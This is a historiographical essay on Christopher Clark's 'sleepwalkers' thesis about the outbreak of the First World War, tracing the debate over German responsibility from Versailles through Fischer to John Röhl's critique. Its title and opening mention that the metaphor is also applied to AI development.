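# Sleepwalking as a metaphor for the outbreak of war in 1914 and for AI risk

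## How did the war of 1914 begin, and who was blamed before Clark?

People who "sleepwalk into" a disaster drift towards it without noticing. In 2012 the historian Christopher Clark applied the metaphor to the outbreak of the First World War in his book *The Sleepwalkers*. Politicians have since applied it to other crises, and people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to the companies and governments developing it. Several historians think the metaphor is wrong even for 1914, because they believe the leaders who took Europe to war knew quite well what they were risking. Their disagreement with Clark concerns the events of five weeks in the summer of 1914, and it grew out of an argument over blame that was almost a century old when his book appeared.

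### Five weeks in 1914

Six European states counted as Great Powers in 1914. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance, while France, Russia and Britain formed a looser alignment, the Entente. Italy stayed out when the fighting began, and historians call Germany and Austria-Hungary the Central Powers. All six governments feared that a great war was coming sooner or later, yet they had avoided one several times, usually through conferences and mediation. The historian Annika Mombauer emphasizes this in *July Crisis 1914*, her article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online on the diplomatic crisis that ended in war.

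Tension centered on Serbia, which had won two Balkan wars in 1912 and 1913, nearly doubling its territory and growing from 3 million to 4.5 million people. Its government hoped to bring in still more Serbs, many of whom lived under Austro-Hungarian rule, including in Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary had annexed in 1908.

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital. An accomplice had thrown a bomb at the couple earlier that day and missed. Princip got his chance because apparently nobody had told the leading driver about a change of route, and the Archduke's car had to reverse and stopped in front of him. The head of Serbian military intelligence and his secret society of officers, the Black Hand, were behind the plot, which the Serbian government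 had not sanctioned. Franz Ferdinand had opposed a war with Serbia. The day after his death the chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff demanded one, but the foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, first wanted to know Germany's position.

On 5 July, Count Hoyos, an Austro-Hungarian envoy, brought a letter from his emperor to Berlin, and Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Germany's full support, even if war with Russia followed. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, completed the promise the next day in a telegram to his ambassador in Vienna (the text is in Project Rastko's *Germany's 'Blank Cheque' to Austria-Hungary, 6 July 1914*). Historians call this promise the blank cheque. According to Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, some think Germany was trying to turn a regional crisis into a European war, and others think it was trying to keep a Balkan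 war local.

For more than two weeks after that, outsiders saw little. On 7 July all the Austro-Hungarian ministers except the Hungarian prime minister agreed to provoke a war by making demands that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. They then waited, because many soldiers were on harvest leave and because the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was due in St Petersburg from 21 to 23 July, where he and the Tsar could have agreed on a joint response in person. Leading men in both Vienna and Berlin went on holiday to keep up an appearance of calm.

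Austria-Hungary's envoy delivered the ultimatum in Belgrade at six in the evening on 23 July, as Poincaré was leaving Russia, and gave the Serbian government forty-eight hours to reply. The note required Serbia to suppress hostile publications, dismiss officers and officials who had spread propaganda against Austria-Hungary, and work with Austrian agencies against subversive movements on Serbian soil. Serbia accepted almost everything, but the envoy had orders to break off relations whatever the reply, and he left Belgrade. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, repeatedly proposed a conference, but the Germans supported the idea half-heartedly and the Austrians did not take it up.

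Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, in a telegram that Berchtold sent at 11.10 a.m. Project Rastko's *The Austro-Hungarian Declaration of War on Serbia (1914)* reprints the telegram. Austro-Hungarian warships on the Danube shelled Belgrade in the early hours of 29 July.

Russia had begun preparatory military measures on 26 July. On 30 July it ordered general mobilisation, the calling-up of its whole army, and historians still dispute whether that step made a wider war unavoidable. It did put pressure on Germany, whose generals had only one plan for fighting France and Russia at once. This plan, known as the Schlieffen Plan, depended on speed and on a march through neutral Belgium, so each day Russia prepared left them less time. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Its troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August and Belgium on 4 August. Grey had refused throughout July to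 commit Britain to either side, partly because his own cabinet could not agree. The invasion of Belgium gave him a reason to do so, and Britain declared war on Germany the same day.

What each government wanted will fit into a line, if a rough one:

- Austria-Hungary wanted a final reckoning with Serbia, whose agitation among the Slav peoples threatened to pull the empire apart.
- Germany wanted to prop up its ally and to break the Entente, by diplomacy or by war, before Russia grew too strong.
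- Serbia wanted to unite the Serbs, which meant weakening Austria-Hungary, and it counted on Russian help.
- Russia wanted to shield Serbia and to keep its standing as protector of the Slavs.
- France wanted to remain a Great Power and feared that an ever stronger Russia would one day abandon it.
- Britain wanted a balance of power on the continent, a safe empire and good terms with France and Russia.

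### The verdict of Versailles

Before the fighting began, each government tried to look like the victim, because none expected its people to volunteer for a war of aggression. Poincaré's government held French troops ten kilometres back from the border so that no stray incident could make France the aggressor. The German leadership waited for Russia to mobilise first, and on 1 August an admiral at the Kaiser's court wrote in his diary that it had "succeeded very well in making us appear as the attacked". These efforts are a reason for caution when a statesman of 1914 describes his own conduct as defensive.

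After Germany's defeat, the victors assigned responsibility for the war in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. Under Article 231, Germany accepted responsibility, for itself and its allies, for all the loss and damage of a war that "the aggression of Germany and her allies" had imposed on the other side. The word "guilt" does not occur in the article. William Mulligan explains in a survey of the debate for 1914-1918-online that the American delegation included the article so that the claim for reparations would have a legal basis and not rest merely on the right of the victor. The German foreign minister, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, attacked it as the "war guilt clause". In Mulligan's reading, this turned a statement about legal and political liability into one about national honour, and most Germans came to understand it that way.

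The German Foreign Office then set up a section to discredit the clause. It paid for journals and lecture tours and published more than forty volumes of diplomatic documents. The editors left out some of the Kaiser's more revealing marginal notes and falsified some documents. Other governments replied with their own collections, which were hardly more candid. Harold Temperley, a historian who worked on the British volumes, admitted that "we cannot, of course, tell the whole truth".

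These volumes gave historians evidence and also influenced how they interpreted the war. The German and French series began with the aftermath of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, so anyone who read them in order went through decades of rivalry before reaching July 1914. This made the war look like the product of a faulty international system and the decisions of a few men in one month seem less important.

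### Slithering over the brink

By the 1930s a compromise had taken hold that blamed impersonal forces for the war and put little blame on the German leaders of 1914. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister in the second half of the war, gave its best-known expression in his *War Memoirs* of 1933, writing that Europe had "slithered over the brink into the boiling cauldron of war". *Into War* (1933), an article about the memoirs in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, also quoted his line "Nobody wanted a world war."

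Most people could accept this compromise. Mombauer, in *Guilt or Responsibility?*, her 2015 review essay on a hundred years of the debate, calls the consensus conciliatory, which fits the diplomacy of a time when Britain was readmitting Germany to international life and later trying to appease it. The documents supported the consensus less than its popularity suggests. Pierre Renouvin, the leading French diplomatic historian between the wars, had lost his left arm in the fighting of 1917 but wrote calmly about the war's causes. He still concluded that German and Austro-Hungarian leaders were primarily responsible, because they had been willing to risk war. The Italian journalist Luigi Albertini, whose vast study came out during the Second World War, criticized many people, including Grey and the Russian foreign minister. He described a "chain of recklessness and error", which sounds close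 to Lloyd George's view, but he held Germany's military planners ultimately responsible.

The interwar compromise over blame for 1914 survived the Second World War. Germany's responsibility for that war was clear, and few West Germans wanted to reopen the question of the first. In the early 1950s a commission of French and German historians, including Pierre Renouvin, recommended that school textbooks adopt the interwar interpretation.

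### Fischer's attack

Fritz Fischer, a professor at Hamburg, ended the arrangement in 1961 with a 900-page book, *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (roughly, "Grasping at World Power"). According to Mombauer's *The Fischer Controversy Fifty Years On* (2012), the book held that Germany had expansionist aims in 1914, pursued them throughout the war, and bore a considerable share of responsibility for its outbreak. Fischer later argued that German leaders had been planning a war of aggression since the Kaiser met his military chiefs in December 1912. In his account, they acted out of fear of troubles at home and abroad, which they had brought on themselves by blocking constitutional reform and alarming their neighbours until Germany was isolated.

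Little of this surprised historians in Britain or France, but it caused an uproar in West Germany, partly because of the timing. The Berlin Wall went up in the year the book appeared, while a court in Israel was trying Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust. Fischer's argument linked the Kaiser's Germany to Hitler's, and he later gave one of his books a title meaning that Hitler was no accident. Many of his opponents had also fought in the first war, believing they were defending their country. Gerhard Ritter, the most dogged of them, wrote on a postcard in 1966 that Fischer "no longer exists for me as a colleague". Some of Fischer's critics tried to stop him from lecturing in the United States.

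They also had scholarly objections, some of them good. A furious note by the Kaiser in the margin of a dispatch may show a plan for war or only that he was impulsive, and the meeting of December 1912 is open to the same doubt. Ritter also thought that Fischer had the causes backwards. In his view, German leaders were responding to a real encirclement by France, Russia and Britain, and domestic politics explained little. Fischer also concentrated so much on Germany that he neglected Austria-Hungary. Later research has shown that its leaders wanted their war with Serbia for their own reasons and were not simply Germany's instruments.

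By the 1970s the Fischer thesis was nonetheless the orthodoxy, because the evidence was strong, a younger generation of German historians wanted a more critical account of the national past, and British and American scholars backed Fischer. A reduced version of the thesis lasted. Few historians accepted that Germany had waged a premeditated war of conquest, but from the 1980s most agreed that it bore more responsibility than any other Great Power. Mombauer points out that Fischer had never claimed Germany was solely responsible.

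The large histories of Germany published in the 1990s and around 2000 repeat that judgement with differences of emphasis. Heinrich August Winkler denied that Germany alone was guilty but conceded that it bore the main guilt (*Hauptschuld*). Thomas Nipperdey spread the blame more widely and thought the Russian mobilisation as decisive as the blank cheque. By then historians could disagree on such points civilly, perhaps because the war had passed out of living memory. Specialists went on to examine French and Russian policy more sceptically, and by 2012 many accepted that French and Russian leaders had also been prepared to risk war. Clark's book, published that year, reopened the question of blame.

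### Why historians now say "responsibility"

Winkler still wrote of guilt. Most historians today prefer to write of responsibility, partly because "war guilt" began as a slogan against a treaty clause, and for decades German historians had to defend or accuse their own country when they could have been explaining a decision. Michael Epkenhans, a German historian who thinks German and Austrian risk-taking remains the key to explaining 1914, would like his colleagues to drop the term because of the emotion attached to it.

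Guilt also suggests a trial with one culprit, whereas responsibility can be shared, which suits a crisis in which several governments took fateful steps. Mombauer adds that historians who try to establish guilt tend to judge with hindsight, while those who ask who decided what, and under which pressures, are more likely to understand why a choice seemed reasonable to the person who made it.

Three German academics argued in 2014 that the German Empire could not have been guilty, because the law of 1914 allowed a sovereign state to go to war whenever it could claim an injury to its interests. They were right about the law, but the governments of the time took such pains to look like the injured party that they plainly thought an unprovoked attack would disgrace them.

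Mombauer no longer uses the word "guilt", but she does not think the leaders shared responsibility equally. In her 1914-1918-online article, she argues that even if all the leaders were responsible, those in Vienna and Berlin were more so, because they created the crisis to which those in St Petersburg, Paris and London reacted.

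## What did Clark mean by calling the leaders of 1914 sleepwalkers?

Christopher Clark, an Australian historian at Cambridge, explains the title of *The Sleepwalkers* only on the book's last page. He calls the leaders who took Europe to war sleepwalkers in the sense that they were "watchful but unseeing, haunted by dreams", and blind to how horrible the war would be.

The words "in this sense" refer to the passage just before, about an article in the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* of 5 March 1913. In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, the historian Thomas Laqueur quotes two compliments that Clark found in the article. The journalist praised the "horrific force" of French weapons and also a medical organisation "that we may confidently describe as marvellous". An army needs marvellous surgeons because weapons of that kind do horrific things to bodies, and France's enemies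 had such weapons too. The journalist had these facts available but found them only reassuring. Clark thinks the leaders of 1914 were blind in the same way.

### Watchful, haunted and blind

Clark's closing sentence combines three claims about the leaders, and he has different evidence for each.

The leaders of 1914 watched their rivals. Belgrade lay a few minutes by carriage from the Austro-Hungarian border, and in *Sleepwalkers*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Clark (2014) said that mutual hostility made Serbia and Austria-Hungary perceptive observers of each other. Governments kept asking their ambassadors who was really running policy in the other capitals. An ambassador in St Petersburg might at first name the Tsar, then the war ministry, then the foreign minister.

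Despite all this watching, the leaders were not good forecasters. Sir Arthur Nicolson, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, wrote in May 1914 that he had never seen "such calm international waters". Clark believes that most of the best-informed statesmen in Europe would have agreed with Nicolson that June, because the continent had just come through two Balkan wars without a general conflict. He borrows the historian Margaret MacMillan's idea that repeated crises deaden the sense of danger. Leaders had got through the crises of 1911, 1912 and 1913, and they expected to do so again.

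The dreams that haunted them were stories about honour, decline and lost greatness. Serbian nationalists told one about their defeat by the Turks at Kosovo in 1389, and concluded that wherever Serbs lived there ought to be Serbia. Vienna saw Serbia's gains in the Balkan wars as a setback. In *Pathbreakers High and Low*, his 2024 essay on Clark, the Marxist historian Perry Anderson describes the "mounting fears and fancies" that followed there. Clark also sees a "crisis of masculinity" among the statesmen of 1914, who preferred unyielding force to the flexibility of an earlier generation. Laqueur objects that problems with masculinity have accompanied war since Troy, and he doubts that they mattered more in July 1914 than at any other time.

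Clark's claim that the leaders were blind is the hardest to pin down, because information about modern war was plentiful, as he acknowledged in a 2013 essay for the London Review of Books. Many people had predicted what machine-guns and high explosives would do, and observers of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had seen Japanese infantrymen lying in heaps in front of Russian gun posts. Military experts drew the wrong lesson. They reasoned that Japan had won because its army was prepared to attack and accept far heavier losses, so an attacker should send more men and press harder. On 24 July 1914 the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, wrote that Europe was "within measurable or imaginable distance of real Armageddon" but added that Britain would probably be a spectator.

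Sleepwalking in Clark's sense means being alert to rivals' moves but blind to the horror that one's own decisions will cause. Such a person may know that he is risking a war, unlike an ordinary sleepwalker, who does not notice the danger.

### How rather than why

By 1991 the American historian John Langdon had counted 25,000 books and articles in English on the origins of the war. Historians had already blamed everybody, nobody and each Great Power in turn, so Clark looked for a new question and asked how peace became war, rather than why the war came about.

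Clark admits that the questions of how and why the war began are hard to separate, but he thinks that asking why misleads historians. It sends them looking for large causes such as nationalism, imperialism or the arms race. As these causes add up, war comes to seem inevitable, and the men who made the decisions seem to be merely carrying out forces beyond their control. Clark calls this an illusion. Asking why also leads to blame, as a Bulgarian historian of the Balkan wars observed: "Once we ask the question 'why', guilt soon becomes the focal point." A historian who starts with a suspect collects evidence against that suspect and stops looking at how everyone else behaved.

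Clark had learned the subject in that form. His history teacher in Sydney, a former pupil of Fritz Fischer, told the boys to remember five German provocations: building ships, challenging France in Morocco, supporting Austria-Hungary over Bosnia, challenging France in Morocco again, and issuing the blank cheque. Clark still thinks that all five happened and matter, but he objects that the list leaves out what the other powers were doing. He says that Fischer "took no interest whatsoever in any other state" and that his books amounted to a claim of "sole culpability", although Fischer never used those words. In a 2024 essay, also for the London Review of Books, Clark supports this reading with Fischer's 1965 remark that a will for war had existed "solely and exclusively" on the German side in July 1914. The remark is hard to reconcile with Mombauer's point that Fischer never held Germany solely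 responsible.

Starting with "how" also leads Clark to write about the kings, ministers, generals, ambassadors and officials who made the decisions. *The players who let the First World War happen* (Manning, 2013) quotes him as saying that the events of July "make sense only when we illuminate the journeys" of these people. Clark describes his story as "saturated with agency", meaning that people are making choices on nearly every page.

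Clark's method has a precedent in the work of the American historian Sidney Fay. In 1928 Fay wrote that war had come because leaders in each country did certain things, or failed to do others, so that many people shared the responsibility in differing degrees. Laqueur thinks this sums up Clark's view. Mombauer observes that by the war's centenary, accounts centred on a single government had lost favour with historians.

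### Starting in Belgrade

Clark begins in 1903, when Serbian officers broke into the palace in Belgrade and murdered King Alexandar and Queen Draga. One of the plotters, Dragutin Dimitrijević, known as Apis, helped found the Black Hand in 1911. In 1913 he became head of Serbian military intelligence, and in that post he arranged to smuggle Princip and the other assassins into Bosnia with their weapons.

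Clark says that the Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, knew that guns and young men were crossing the border but could not control the network moving them. Pašić gave Austria-Hungary only the vaguest warnings. Clark concludes that Vienna had a real grievance and that the other powers should have taken it more seriously.

Clark gives Serbia and Austria-Hungary about sixty pages each, more than he spends on the internal politics of any other country that went to war. Anderson calls the Serbian chapter the most arresting novelty in the book. The Austro-Hungarian chapter defends an empire that historians often describe as backward. Clark points to one of the fastest growth rates in Europe, higher enrolment in elementary schools than in France or Germany, and courts that treated people predictably. A reader who has finished both chapters is likely to see the crisis of 1914 as a functioning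 state's response to terrorism from a neighbouring country.

Clark has himself argued that a book's opening matters. In a London Review of Books essay, he criticised MacMillan for beginning with German troops burning the Belgian city of Louvain in August 1914. He wrote that the fire could not explain a war that had already started, yet it affects how the reader sees everything that follows. Clark has a better reason for opening with the murders of 1903, because they came before the war and one of the murderers had a direct part in it. His opening still inclines the reader towards Vienna. Anderson praises the book for its even-handed judgements, but Purdue (2012), reviewing it for Times Higher Education, notices Clark's sympathy for Austria-Hungary's predicament and thinks it shifts attention towards Russia.

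Clark also draws attention to Italy's attack on Ottoman Libya in 1911, which most accounts mention only in passing. Italy attacked without provocation because it wanted the territory. This encouraged the Balkan states to seize Ottoman land, which led to the two Balkan wars and an enlarged Serbia. Miroslav Spalajković, a former Serbian diplomat, said in 1924 that everything afterwards had evolved from "that first aggression". Clark uses the episode to argue against Fischer's picture of a peaceful Europe that one aggressive power disturbed.

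### Risk in every continental capital

By 1907 Europe had divided into two groups of allies, but Clark does not think this made war certain. Governments still made agreements across the divide, as Russia and Germany did in 1910. He thinks much of the danger came from uncertainty about whether allies would keep their promises.

It was also unclear who was making the promises. Clark counts sixteen French foreign ministers during Grey's time at the Foreign Office. The French ambassador in London, Paul Cambon, boasted that he burned instructions from Paris when he disliked them. Most of Grey's cabinet colleagues did not support his foreign policy, and most did not know of Britain's military understanding with France. Purdue says there was "no one really in charge" of any state that went to war, though Clark would say instead that many people were each partly in charge.

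In Clark's account, Austria-Hungary and Germany wanted a short, local war in July 1914 to punish Serbia, and knowingly risked a war with Russia to get it. He finds the same willingness to take risks on the other side. Russia had encouraged the Balkan states against Austria-Hungary, and in July it decided to support Serbia whatever happened. Pašić and his colleagues were inclined to accept Austria-Hungary's ultimatum until they learned by telegram that Russia was taking military measures. They then wrote an evasive reply, and Clark disputes the usual view that it conceded almost everything. He thinks the ultimatum's demands were milder than those NATO governments made of Yugoslavia at Rambouillet in 1999.

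French leaders did nothing to hold Russia back. Poincaré spent his visit to St Petersburg encouraging Russia to be firm, and neither government showed any interest in Austria-Hungary's evidence about the assassination. French leaders saw the Balkan quarrel as an opportunity for Germany, and thought Germany had to be stopped there. In late July, Germany suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and then halt, holding the city as a guarantee. Clark thinks Russia's military preparations moved too fast for this idea to work.

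Clark also criticizes Grey, calling his proposals for mediation "half-hearted" and marked by "partisan indifference" to Austria-Hungary's position. Other historians think it was Germany that was half-hearted about mediation. Norman Frink, a reader in Oregon, made the same point in a letter to the London Review of Books, saying that Clark gave too little weight to Germany's refusal of Grey's conference and its failure to answer the Tsar's suggestion of referring the dispute to The Hague.

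Frink also objected that Clark had approved of an account by the historian Sean McMeekin in which Russian measures left Germany "no choice" but to mobilise, yet had ended the same essay by endorsing MacMillan's remark that "there are always choices". Clark replied that Russia had been moving troops towards the German frontier for a week before Germany declared war and had been the first Great Power to order general mobilisation, but he insisted that this was no reason to blame Russia. He did not answer the point about choices, which was a fair one, because if the leaders were free to decide, the German leaders were free on 1 August as well.

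### An improbable war

Clark's emphasis on choice leads him to deny that the war was inevitable. It "did not have to happen", he told his audience at Gresham College, and was not "a volcanic eruption". He speculates about how events might have gone differently. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the cautious chairman of Russia's council of ministers, might have restrained the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, if he had not lost his post a few months before the crisis. Austria-Hungary might have attacked Serbia straight after the assassination, while it still had much of the world's sympathy, or someone other than Grey might have been Britain's foreign secretary.

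In his 2013 essay Clark went further and suggested that the war "may actually have been improbable". He relied on research by T. G. Otte, who found that on the eve of the crisis the British Foreign Office was close to dropping its agreement with Russia and seeking better relations with Germany. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the rest of Clark's case, because Britain had not yet changed its policy, and the change could have either calmed Europe or alarmed France and Russia into acting sooner.

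Clark sees little use in a verdict on who was guilty of a war that, in his view, nobody planned and many people helped to bring about. He calls its outbreak "a tragedy, not a crime", and adds that a historian will find no culprit standing over the corpse as in an Agatha Christie novel. He does acknowledge the "belligerence and imperialist paranoia" of Austrian and German policy-makers in his conclusion, which E-International Relations' *Review* of the book quotes, and says that Fischer and his allies were right to study it. But "the Germans were not the only imperialists", he continues, and the crisis grew out of a political culture that all the leaders shared. In his answer to Frink, he concluded that "blame" may be "an unhelpful category" when so many people share responsibility. That does not quite follow, because people who share responsibility can still deserve very different amounts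 of blame.

### The title against the book

Laqueur thinks *The Sleepwalkers* is the best book he knows on the origins of the war, but he thinks its title is wrong. Clark spends hundreds of pages following men who take "watchful calculated steps", which sleepwalkers don't do. Laqueur also thinks one newspaper article is slight evidence for a claim about the blindness of an entire generation. He would have liked Clark to explain why alert people failed to see what the evidence showed about modern war. Finally, he complains that the metaphor hides what Clark's narrative shows very well, that people understand what they have done only afterwards.

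Clark has a partial answer to the first of these complaints. He describes his sleepwalkers as watchful, so he evidently does not mean that they were unaware of what they were doing. In his account, they saw the risk of war but failed to imagine the war itself. This narrower claim explains much less than the title suggests, because the same governments were presumably just as blind to the horrors of war in 1912 and 1913, when they kept the peace. Their blindness may explain why leaders were willing to gamble, but only the decisions that Clark describes in the rest of the book explain why the gamble failed in 1914.

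Many summaries misstate Clark's claim. One common version says that each country unwittingly stumbled into the war. But Clark's sleepwalkers are individuals, and much of his argument is that "Germany" or "Russia" seldom acted as a single mind. Nor were these individuals unwitting, since he describes them accepting the risk of a general war. Friendly reviewers have made the same mistake. Purdue writes that Europe "sleepwalked towards" the conflict and contrasts this with moving towards it deliberately. Jones, in *Let's not be beastly to the Germans*, introduces the book with the question of how Europe "stumbled into" the abyss. *Behind the Storm*, a review in The Nation, gives nearly the opposite reading and places Clark among the historians who blame a small circle of diplomats, kings and generals.

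The Nation's reviewer is closer to what Clark wrote. Clark agrees with Lloyd George that nobody wanted a world war, but he says that individuals chose this one. On that point he is nearer to Fischer than to Lloyd George, though he finds those individuals in several capitals and Fischer looked for them in Berlin. Clark is partly responsible for the confusion, since he put a word for unconscious movement on the cover and didn't explain his special use of it until the final page. As Anderson notes, the title became a catchword for politicians almost at once, and most people who hear it from a politician will understand it in the everyday sense.

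## What do the documents show about German and Austrian risk-taking?

Clark finds men in every continental capital who were ready to gamble with war, and Mombauer agrees that he proves it. But she writes that much of the surviving evidence of German scheming before the war "is not cited" in *The Sleepwalkers*, and that Germany would have looked worse if Clark had studied its leaders as closely as those of France, Russia or Serbia.

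John Röhl, the biographer of Kaiser Wilhelm II, pressed this charge hardest. He made it in the weekly *Die Zeit* on 22 May 2014, in an essay whose title means roughly "Now is the time to strike!", and repeated it that November in a lecture at the University of Sussex. In July 2014 he also took part in a written debate over the documents, *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014), with the political scientist Jack Levy and the historians William Mulligan and Thomas Otte.

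Historians draw three accounts of German policy from these documents. Fritz Fischer, and Röhl at his most emphatic, hold that Germany's leaders planned a European war and used the murders at Sarajevo to start it. Gerd Krumeich, a German historian of the war, thinks they backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia to test whether Russia would fight, and were prepared to accept a great war if it did. Herfried Münkler, a political scientist in Berlin, thinks they wanted a small war in the Balkans and expected it to stay small. Some of the most quoted documents fit all three accounts equally well.

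### Röhl's case against Clark

Röhl (2015) is the printed text of the Sussex lecture, and a hostile blog post, *The Great War Revisted or the Last Gasp of the 'Old Hats'?* (2015), reproduces its central passage. Röhl argues that Clark claims to blame no government more than another but in practice blames Serbia most, then Russia, then France, then Britain. He says Clark portrays Austria-Hungary as doing its best to avoid war and omits the evidence that Germany intended one.

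Röhl sees this as a return of Lloyd George's picture of nations slithering over the brink. He thinks the interwar agreement behind that picture rested on wishful thinking, because people in Britain wanted to believe the slaughter had been pointless and the German right wanted to be rid of the Versailles treaty. After 1933 Hitler's regime burned critical books and drove democratic historians into exile, and the few British scholars who could read old German handwriting lost hope of seeing the archives. Fischer's finds of the late 1950s are therefore very important to Röhl, who compares them with Galileo's observation of the moons of Jupiter, an "incontrovertible proof, however faint".

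Röhl's summary of Clark is unfair about Austria-Hungary, because Clark wrote that Vienna and Berlin wanted a war with Serbia and knowingly risked one with Russia. The comparison with Galileo doesn't help much either, because Clark and his allies accept that most of these documents exist and disagree with Röhl about what the men who wrote them intended. Röhl's charge that Clark left out evidence is more serious and can be checked.

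### The Kaiser's meeting of 8 December 1912

In autumn 1912, after its victories in the First Balkan War, Serbia wanted a strip of land reaching the Adriatic, and Austria-Hungary would not allow it. On 19 November the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, told Vienna that it could count on Germany if the quarrel led to war with Russia. Nine days later Bethmann Hollweg told the prime ministers of the South German states that if Austria-Hungary had to fight for its position as a Great Power, "regardless of the cause", Germany must stand by it. He said much the same in parliament on 2 December.

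Raymond Poincaré then had the French ambassador in London ask Grey what Britain would do if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, Russia came to Serbia's defence, Germany joined in against Russia, and France had to support Russia. This scenario matched the events of the summer of 1914. On 3 December Lord Haldane, a British cabinet minister, told the German ambassador on Grey's behalf that Britain was unlikely to remain a "passive observer" and could not let Germany crush France.

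On hearing this, the Kaiser summoned his generals and admirals to the palace in Berlin on Sunday 8 December. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted war, "the sooner the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz preferred to postpone it for a year and a half. Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, who headed the Kaiser's naval cabinet, wrote a long account of the meeting in his diary straight afterwards. He remarked that the result "amounted to almost nothing".

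Historians, including Clark, have cited this remark to dismiss the meeting as unimportant. But Walter Görlitz, who edited Müller's diary for publication, cut the next sentence, in which Müller complained that Moltke had not drawn the logical conclusion from his own words. Müller thought Germany should send Russia or France or both an ultimatum that would "unleash war with right on our side". In the full entry, "almost nothing" is the complaint of a man who had wanted war at once. Röhl published his findings about the meeting in 1969, but the shortened version is still in use.

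However, the full entry does not prove that anyone planned the war of 1914. Fischer believed that those at the meeting had scheduled a war for eighteen months later, but Röhl thinks he was wrong. In Röhl's reconstruction, Germany's leaders had decided in November to fight France and Russia if Russia intervened over Serbia, then backed out on 8 December because of Britain. He argues that this "panicky retreat" is not evidence that they had scheduled a war.

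He does believe that two decisions at the meeting caused trouble later. One led to a large army bill in 1913, which pushed France and Russia to enlarge their own forces and gave Germany a reason to strike while it was ahead. The other, made by the Kaiser and his admirals, was to put off any clash with Britain until the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea could take the biggest battleships. Röhl asks whether it was a coincidence that the battleship *Kaiserin* passed through the canal on 25 July 1914. It may well have been, since the canal opened to such ships when the construction work was done, while the timing of the crisis depended on when Gavrilo Princip shot Franz Ferdinand.

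Otte, in the debate with Levy and colleagues, gives the best rival reading. Bethmann Hollweg was not at the meeting and mocked it as the Kaiser "playing war again". No systematic preparation for war followed, and Germany worked out no joint plan with Austria-Hungary. Röhl replies that Bethmann Hollweg was no dove in this affair, because he and Kiderlen-Wächter had been urging a reluctant Kaiser to support Austria-Hungary since early November. This refutes the idea that only the soldiers and the excitable Kaiser were dangerous. Röhl's answer on planning is weaker. He cites a complaint by the chancellor's deputy about the work of "preparing for a possible mobilisation", and a second meeting in May 1913 about which, he admits, "we know too little".

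Röhl isn't consistent. He denies that the meeting set a timetable, but in the same debate he says that in 1914 the same men carried out a "carefully-laid but disastrously miscalculated plan". In a 2013 interview with Die Zeit, Clark said that if the Germans had fixed the date in advance, as he took Röhl to claim, the murder at Sarajevo would be irrelevant. That is a sound objection to Fischer, but it doesn't apply to Röhl's corrected account, in which Germany's leaders had no date in mind and had already shown that they would fight over Serbia.

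### Moltke's wish for an early war

A preventive war is one that a government starts now because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. Moltke wanted one because Russia planned to make its army 40 per cent larger by 1917, and new railways in Russian Poland were shortening the time it needed to mobilise. Both changes made the Schlieffen Plan less likely to work, because they left Germany less time to defeat France first. According to Levy, German leaders concluded that from 1917 they could no longer be confident of beating both France and Russia. When the war ministry refused Moltke more men because of the cost, he decided that war was the only way out.

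On 12 May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, met his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, at the spa of Karlsbad. They agreed that things were "still favourable for us" and that they should be ready, on a suitable occasion, "if necessary, to begin the war". They also agreed that the civilian statesmen could not yet be won over.

Röhl also cites a 1916 letter in which Moltke lamented his idleness in a war "which I have prepared and initiated". Moltke had lost his command after the failure on the Marne in September 1914, so he may have wanted to exaggerate his part in events. The Karlsbad agreement is better evidence because it dates from before the crisis. Mulligan cautions that soldiers had pressed for preventive wars several times since 1871 without ever overcoming civilian opposition, and the two generals acknowledged this at Karlsbad.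 Still, when an occasion for war arose seven weeks later, the heads of both armies had already agreed to use it.

Röhl even asks whether it is "unthinkable" that German soldiers knew about the assassins beforehand. He points out that on 16 June the quartermaster-general in Berlin, Count Waldersee, asked the military representatives of Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg to stop sending written reports home. Röhl offers nothing to connect this instruction with Sarajevo, and the speculation detracts from his stronger evidence.

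### The blank cheque

The best source for the first half of the blank cheque is a dispatch by Count Szögyény, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, about his visit to the Kaiser on 5 July. Before lunch Wilhelm warned him of "a serious European complication". After lunch, when the ambassador had appealed to the solidarity of monarchs, Wilhelm promised loyal support. Otte finds the offer somewhat casual. He sees no collective decision behind it, only several men with their own calculations, and the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, was away on his honeymoon. He concludes that the Germans "were not criminal in their intent; they were criminally stupid".

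It is hard to call the Kaiser a sleepwalker in the everyday sense, because he named the danger himself, then changed his mind and accepted it within hours. He did so partly because he thought the risk was small. Mulligan notes that Wilhelm thought Britain was on the edge of civil war, France was in financial trouble and Russia was far from ready to fight. On 5 and 6 July, German leaders also remarked that Russia was unready and would therefore probably stay out. Those remarks fit poorly with the idea that they wanted a preventive war against Russia, which would have required Russia to fight.

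Winkler's *And deliver us from the war guilt* disputes Münkler's argument that Berlin took a calculated risk so that Vienna could carry out a limited attack on Serbia, and hoped this would prevent a war with Russia. The best evidence for Münkler's argument is Germany's pressure on Austria-Hungary to hurry. German leaders thought Europe would tolerate a quick attack while the murders were fresh, and Otte agrees that the other powers would have stayed out if Austria-Hungary had swiftly occupied Belgrade and then made limited demands.

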